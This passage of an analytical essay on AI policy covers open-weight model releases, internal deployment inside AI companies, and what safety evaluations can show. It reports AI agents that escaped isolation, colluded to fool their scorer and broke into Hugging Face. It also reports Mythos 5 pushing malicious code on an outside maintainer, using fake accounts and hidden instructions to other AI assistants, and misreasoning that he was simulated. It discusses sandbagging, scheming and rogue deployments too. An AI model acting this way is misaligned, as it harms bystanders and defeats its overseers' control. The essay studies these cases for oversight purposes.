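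Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones. These interests are no reason to dismiss either argument. The case for openness seems very strong for the great majority of models and much weaker for one that could help start a pandemic. Somebody has to tell these two kinds of model apart before publication, using tests that cannot prove a model lacks a dangerous ability.

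### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can't guard a model after publishing it, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

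The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked them by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Refusal training often fails under a much smaller attack.

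The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents could get around much of the protection. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts for itself. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to complete a weapon.

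In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, on a model near the frontier. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), its researchers had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. They traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. They removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

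The model was then tested on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

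The new training had added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Hacking was probably harder to remove than the biology in *Deep Ignorance* because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer can delete articles on dangerous viruses without making a model noticeably worse at writing emails, but finding flaws in programs is close to everyday programming work.

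Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, but it released the model anyway because it judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Those closed models are a weak baseline for the reasons above. The comparison with DeepSeek supports the decision better, since attackers could already download a model that scored higher on this test. Still, if every open developer follows Moonshot's rule, the hacking ability available to anyone will rise as fast as that of closed models, with a delay of a few months.

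Moonshot deserves credit for publishing results with and without the cuts, so others can see how little the cuts achieved. Other open-weight developers could easily do the same.

### Weights published abroad

A government that wants to prevent the release of dangerous weights has the most power over developers in its own country, but even there it may face legal limits. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case it does.

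Against a foreign developer, most of the options come too late or miss the people who matter.

| Measure | What it could do | Who could still use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid domestic companies to use the model | Keep it out of their products | Criminals, and everyone abroad |
| Forbid cloud companies to host it | Make a very large model harder to run | Anyone with the hardware or a foreign supplier |
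| Require a test before it can enter the market | Give the developer a reason to test early | Anyone willing to ignore the rule |
| Restrict exports of advanced chips | Slow the training of future models | Everyone, if the weights are already public |
| Agree on tests with the developer's government | Stop publication altogether | Nobody outside the developer, if the agreement holds |

A hosting ban would somewhat limit the use of the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than a home computer has. But a well-funded gang could rent servers in another country.

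The Trump administration seriously considered several of these measures in the summer of 2026. The New York Times reported that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration backed off after the technology industry protested. The White House's voluntary framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of the framework in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

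The main objection to a ban on business use, made by Anthropic's Amodei, is that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. A proposal published in Just Security would let any model, Chinese or American, onto the American market once it had passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality and would give developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate. But like a British or European ban, it would apply only in the home market.

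Only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. It already screens models before companies offer them to the public in China, though mainly for political content. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't settled how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. Such an agreement wouldn't cover hacking, but it would cover the danger where a single mistaken release could do the most harm.

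### Staged release and time to prepare

A developer can lower the risk of an irreversible mistake by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Developers now usually offer the model as a service first. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders had 12 days to find problems while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

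Twelve days is long enough for automated tests but not for full attacks by experts. A longer stage would help, provided someone uses it to look for problems and the developer has said in advance which findings would lead it to keep the weights private. Testers would also need to modify the model as attackers later will, and the developer should publish the weights only if the modified model is still well below a dangerous level.

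For models that are published, the lag behind closed models gives defenders some warning. Defenders can see from a closed model what open ones may be able to do a few months later, and its developer can let them use it first to find and repair flaws. AISI calls this lag "preparation time". In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had yet measured, in Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At a lag of four to seven months, open models would catch up between August and November, although AISI cautioned that its past measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat jumps of that size.

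A few months may be enough for a browser company to repair its software, but the repair creates some danger. Software companies often publish a fix's code before they deliver the fix to users, and a capable model can work backwards from the code to the flaw. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox and produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Companies will have to shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it on people's computers.

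Many organisations will need more time to prepare than the lag allows. A hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, and a country can't expand its vaccine production in four months. The lag is too short to be the main defence against such dangers, so the decision to publish has to wait until defenders are ready.

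## Use inside the company before release

Most safety tests take place shortly before release, on the assumption that a model can't hurt the public until the public can use it. But a company can use a new model internally as soon as it is good enough, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and may never release it.

### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without release. It differs from training, when the developer is still adjusting the model's weights, and from research testing, when staff give the model tasks only to learn about the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats a system as internally deployed once it starts performing tasks and producing value for its developer.

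In practice these activities overlap. A model that writes the company's billing software is plainly in internal deployment. If it writes the software that will train the next model, the company relies on its code just as much but can also call the work research. A model that designs experiments, runs them overnight and reports the results is harder to classify, because the company is using it, learning what it can do and developing its successor all at once.

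A company may avoid some legal duties by describing its internal use of an AI system as research rather than operations. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes into use, and a California law applies one of its duties to "extensive" internal use without defining "extensive".

The version employees use can also differ greatly from the product. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read private code, change experimental software, start training runs and use other AI systems. Tests of the customer version reveal little about a model with these powers.

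### Four routes to harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it privately. Testing before sale suits cars, which mainly endanger people once they are on the road, but METR argued against waiting until an AI model's release to address its dangers.

Thieves can steal a model before its release, because the weights are on the company's computers once the model has been trained. Anyone who copies them can use the model without the company's safeguards. METR pointed out that this danger is unusually hard to undo. A company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as it keeps them. Good security is expensive and slows researchers down, so competition pushes companies to accept more of this risk than the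 public would.

Employees could also misuse the model. Someone with a helpful-only version wouldn't need to get past refusals, and colleagues might not notice how that person was using it. METR was also concerned about senior staff, since society probably doesn't want a few people secretly deciding how to use an extremely powerful system.

The model might also do harm that nobody asked for. According to METR, it could sabotage the company's research, try to copy its own weights to outside computers, or try to persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen during training, before any tests of the finished model.

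*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, describes the fourth route, an unseen acceleration of AI research. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model can do their job, the leading company can use it to extend its lead, and may see less reason to sell it. The public would still judge progress by released models while the company used much stronger ones internally.

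Stix and colleagues describe two threats that could follow from this. In the first, the company unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model would gain access to computing power and the company's research, perhaps including its safety research. It might, for instance, leave a flaw in the tests its successor has to pass. In the second, the model does what its owners want, and a rapid, hidden improvement in AI gives them enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

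The second threat requires one company to build a long lead without anyone noticing. That seems unlikely while several companies keep releasing models of similar strength within weeks of each other, though it would be more likely if research sped up much more at one company than at the rest. The first threat requires only a model that can hide its aims and a company that trusts it with important work.

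### How much research the models already do

In 2025, discussion of internal use was mostly about the future. By the autumn of 2026, one company, Anthropic, had published figures. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models and people still supervised the work, the trend is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

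Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research led by AI, along with how well people oversee the actions of the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These are useful choices because a model that leads a quarter of the research under close supervision is much less worrying than one that does so unsupervised.

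In a securities filing in October, before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said that Claude now writes 90% of the company's code (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). It also said that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Research has sped up by far less than a factor of 45, since a company can produce far more code without improving its models at the same rate. In its assessment from inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to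 help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

Outsiders could not have worked this out, because public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. The evidence has to come from inside the companies, and what a company publishes may be less informative than what it knows. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from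 one of the company's leading indicators.

The public statement was defensible, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, so the public learned of the possible crossing nearly four months later, even though Anthropic was unusually open.

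Companies have strong reasons to continue. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was still collecting its evidence when Dario Amodei publicly urged the whole industry to slow down. He may well mean it, but Anthropic will not slow down alone, for much the same reason that it gave up its promise to pause.

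### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Evidence of danger from the models themselves also grew in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies that gave METR access could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to find and shut it down.

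In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal one, and had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate and got onto the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and seem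 to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they took part anyway because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI's technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Most of the dates below come from that report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
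|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff trace to a hacking evaluation. They let it continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts that system down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
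| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The internal model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. The harm occurred while OpenAI was only testing the model, in the kind of exercise that is supposed to prevent harm, so the model was not in internal deployment in the strict sense either.

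The setting was artificial in some respects. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and it reported no effect on its customers' data. The investigation, quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted power or meant to damage Hugging Face. But they gained high-level access to a real company's systems, and the company had to deal with a break-in whose source it didn't know.

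This was the most serious known case of its kind, but not the only one. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. One of AISI's own tests went wrong in the same month. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded after the Hugging Face attack that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. That is slightly overstated, because criminals still can't use a model they can't reach, but he seems right that a company can no longer treat an unreleased model as harmless.

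### What the law says about internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill. They found three gaps, in scope, timing and information, in how these rules deal with internal deployment. They finished the study in January 2026, so it predates all three proposals now before Congress.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
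|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably, since a company can put a system into service "for own use" | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for large frontier developers with a link to New York |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks over the model's whole life | Explain how the company assesses risks from internal use, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter | Nearly the same as California's, plus registration with the state every two years |
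| When must the company look again? | When it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds | Quarterly, and when the company's own criteria require it | Quarterly, and when the company's own criteria require it |
| What remains unclear? | Where research ends and use begins | What "extensively" means | What "extensively" means |

The EU AI Act may cover a model that a company uses internally before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. But Article 3(11) counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so the exclusion should end once the company starts relying on the model. The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial development shouldn't qualify. The duties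 for general-purpose models apply to models on the market, and a recital treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system in service. No court has tested this reading, which concerns use within the EU. An American company might argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only in its California offices.

The two state laws are more direct, requiring large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Under both laws, developers must also review their assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of time, the amount of computation or how far the company depends on the results. The public reports these laws require are still due only when a developer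 makes a model available to others.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defined deployment as making a system available "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deployment without compliance could not apply to a model kept within the company.

Assessments and reports are hard to time because an internal model has no launch date and often no fixed version. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it and adds tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, a quarterly report now covers about as much progress as the company used to make in six months.

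The lack of information is probably the most serious gap. When a company sells a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A regulator gets none of these signals about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. It may have the power to demand documents, but it can't request records of a model it doesn't know about. Officials will be able to use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running. The quarterly reports in both states are summaries that leave out the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. In Europe, detailed reports on individual models are due when a model goes on sale, so if a model never reached the market, the regulator would mainly see the company's general safety framework.

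Employees can fill part of this gap by reporting safety concerns. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they do so, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents, and California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but incident reports come after the harm has occurred.

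Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about existing law. They reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. That reading could help a regulator willing to argue the point in court, but a company planning its work for the next month needs a clearer answer.

### Secrecy, burden and blurred boundaries

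The companies have legitimate secrets, since an internal model may embody methods that were expensive to develop, and a government office holding such details would attract spies. METR accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. But regulators in other industries see confidential information without publishing it. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing a drug on people. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have shown that something similar is practical in an AI company, although the company still sets the terms.

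Some information is safe enough to publish outright. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic published its own record on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they understood and could monitor their models well enough. A company's duties would then depend on a model's progress in training rather than on its release. However, pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

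A rule that treated every prototype like a product would be a bad one, because it would seriously burden research. Suppose a company trains 200 experimental models a year, and a thorough test of each takes one team three weeks. Testing them all would take 600 weeks of one team's work, enough to occupy about a dozen teams all year. Most of those models would be small or short-lived, and some would exist only for safety research, which often needs models without safeguards.

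Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to highly advanced general systems, which removes most of this burden. Kwon and Casper add that developers already have to take many of the same precautions before a release, so internal use would mostly require them to do the work earlier. This argument works well for a model headed for release, but less well for a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, where the work would be entirely new. In that case, however, the public stood to benefit from the extra work.

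Regulators also have to decide where research ends. They could ask whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions match the danger well, but officials would depend on the company's own description. Or regulators could count the total computation a company has used to run a model and impose duties above a fixed amount. A count is easier to check and harder to dispute, although it would sometimes catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could combine the two, using the count to decide which models a company must declare and the questions to decide what it must do about them. A count would also include heavy use that a company described as testing, such as the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July.

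METR recommended in 2025 that companies forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, protect the weights and monitor their agents. In its primer, Apollo asks companies to test specifically for scheming, restrict who may use the most advanced systems, set up two internal bodies to oversee them, share key findings with government and prepare joint emergency plans. Apollo addressed its proposals to the companies, so without legislation they would have the same weakness as the promises of 2023. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal use.

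Earlier tests would not have prevented the July attack, because it began in a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that none solves the underlying problem of containing something "much smarter than you". The July agents were not that smart, and OpenAI missed or underrated several signs that ordinary monitoring had picked up. METR's comparison with dangerous pathogens is useful because laboratories need strong security before they start work on a virus, even if nobody plans to take it outside. An AI company could likewise have to prove that it can contain and monitor a model before testing what it can do.

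## What a finite set of tests can and cannot show

Even a well-contained test protects the public only if it reveals the danger. The fifth assumption behind the 2023 arrangements is that it will. Whether it does depends on what testers can learn from a limited number of trials.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into computers of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Tests therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

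*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart, gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. When researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo on it, the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in how programs handle memory. After a Google team built better agent software around it, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

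The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do. In this case, the first result was too low by a factor of at least 14. Testers discover such a gap only when someone closes part of it, and they cannot tell how much remains.

Even when a model succeeds at a test, testers need to check how it did so. In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a loophole in the test has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure.

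A failure is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how good the test is. Let *q* be the chance, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and *s* the chance that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is

*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose the chance that a model has the ability, *q*, is 20% before testing. If the test has an 80% chance of catching the ability, *s*, and the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 5%. If *s* is only 20%, that chance is still about 17%, so the testers have learned very little. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test does not on its own provide strong evidence that an ability is missing. That seems slightly too sweeping for a very thorough test, but they are right that the underlying problem is that nobody knows *s*.

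### What a reassuring result takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between people misusing a model and a model causing harm on its own. The standard for misuse testing is clear, since testers need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. They can probably outdo amateurs, because they may have a version without safeguards and may be able to fine-tune it. A hostile government is much harder to outdo, partly because its real abilities are secret. If the weights leak, attackers can do everything the testers can.

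No such standard exists for a model that acts on its own, because it might use its abilities better than any tester could. It might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the skill being tested, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has invented.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers who rely on test results to state their assumptions openly and justify them. Some of these assumptions concern routes to harm, stand-in tasks and elicitation. Two others concern future models, namely that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one and that testers will notice this warning in time.

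A model's failure to attack a small network in a test doesn't show that it is a long way from attacking a large one, or that it is safe to keep training it. One improvement in training or agent software could give it both abilities at once, or it could progress from the milder to the more dangerous one between two tests. If the danger is misuse, the developer can still test the next model before release and hold it back, but that test may come too late if the danger is that the model acts on its own, because it could do harm during training or internal use.

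### The statistics of rare failures

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability. Testers need far more trials to estimate how often it misbehaves, especially if it misbehaves rarely.

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians ask which *p* would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

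(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this limit to a model that people use 100 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
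| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. But ten thousand clean trials can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, testers would need 300 million clean trials. If each took an hour, as a long hacking task easily can, that would be about 34,000 years of running time, though a company could run many at once.

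How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A company can tolerate 30,000 rude answers a day, but not 30,000 that help people grow a pathogen.

### Why real use is not a random sample

The 3/*n* rule is optimistic because it assumes independent trials under the same conditions as later use. A tester might reach 10,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the repeats add almost no information, so the tester has closer to 100 independent trials and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

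Attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, so their requests are not a random sample. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might come up only once in a billion random requests, but after somebody finds it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it every day.

Ordinary conditions also vary more than an average suggests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred during hacking evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

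Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, which staff found while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

A failure rate means little without a description of the situations it covers. The rate of four cases in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is averaged over a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking task with internet access in July 2026, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because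 they cover different models and a different range of misconduct.

### Dangers outside the test

Running more trials doesn't help with a danger that testers haven't thought of. Models learn from an enormous range of material, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that one trained on both language and genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts have missed. Testers can uncover more dangers by hiring people from more fields and asking them to imagine more routes to harm, but nobody will know which dangers they have still missed.

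Tests also become too easy. Before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR (2026) said these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities and that it would have to develop more hard ones. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

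Evaluators can write harder tests, but a task that would take a skilled person several weeks is expensive to design and check. Meanwhile, models keep improving. UK AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months.

A laboratory result may not carry over to real use, even if the test is hard enough. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it. UK AISI tries to make its tests more realistic by simulating attacks that require many steps. These tests can still exaggerate the danger, because a real company may have staff who notice an intruder. They can also understate it, because a real attacker may have months to prepare and an accomplice inside.

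Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence that they will behave well elsewhere. Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret, since a model may break a rule only because it believes no real person will be harmed.

### AISI's study of its own incident

AISI encountered several of these problems together in July 2026. It was running two hacking challenges with internet access on and some safety filters off, to see what the models could do. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

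In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a small open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

The challenge measured whether a model could capture a flag, so the score would not have revealed an attack on a bystander. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute found out because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

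Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". To find out whether this was an honest mistake, AISI replayed the incident on a simulated internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe the method:

1. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically compressed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
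2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.
3. They let the model carry on with the task, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

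A question-based safety test would have produced a very reassuring result for this model. Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for Claude that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training records that might confirm this.

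They then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
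| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These results show that the July attack was not a freak event. The two zeros are harder to interpret. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on the true rate is 1% for Opus 5.5, which had 300 clean runs, and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, which had 500. But if the outcome depends much more on the scenario than on the repeat, each model has only about 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%.

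The models also had different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an account, so it might well attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested, and AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

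The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning invented results, so it might have behaved better on a real network. AISI still recommends treating such misconduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when they were real.

The study covers only hacking challenges, and it relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Even so, it shows how much careful investigators can learn after a failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which AISI had published in April, reported a different alignment test and found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. The July incident didn't contradict that result, because it involved a newer model and a different kind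 of misconduct, but the result also didn't protect the maintainer of the open-source project involved.

### Safety cases and METR's review

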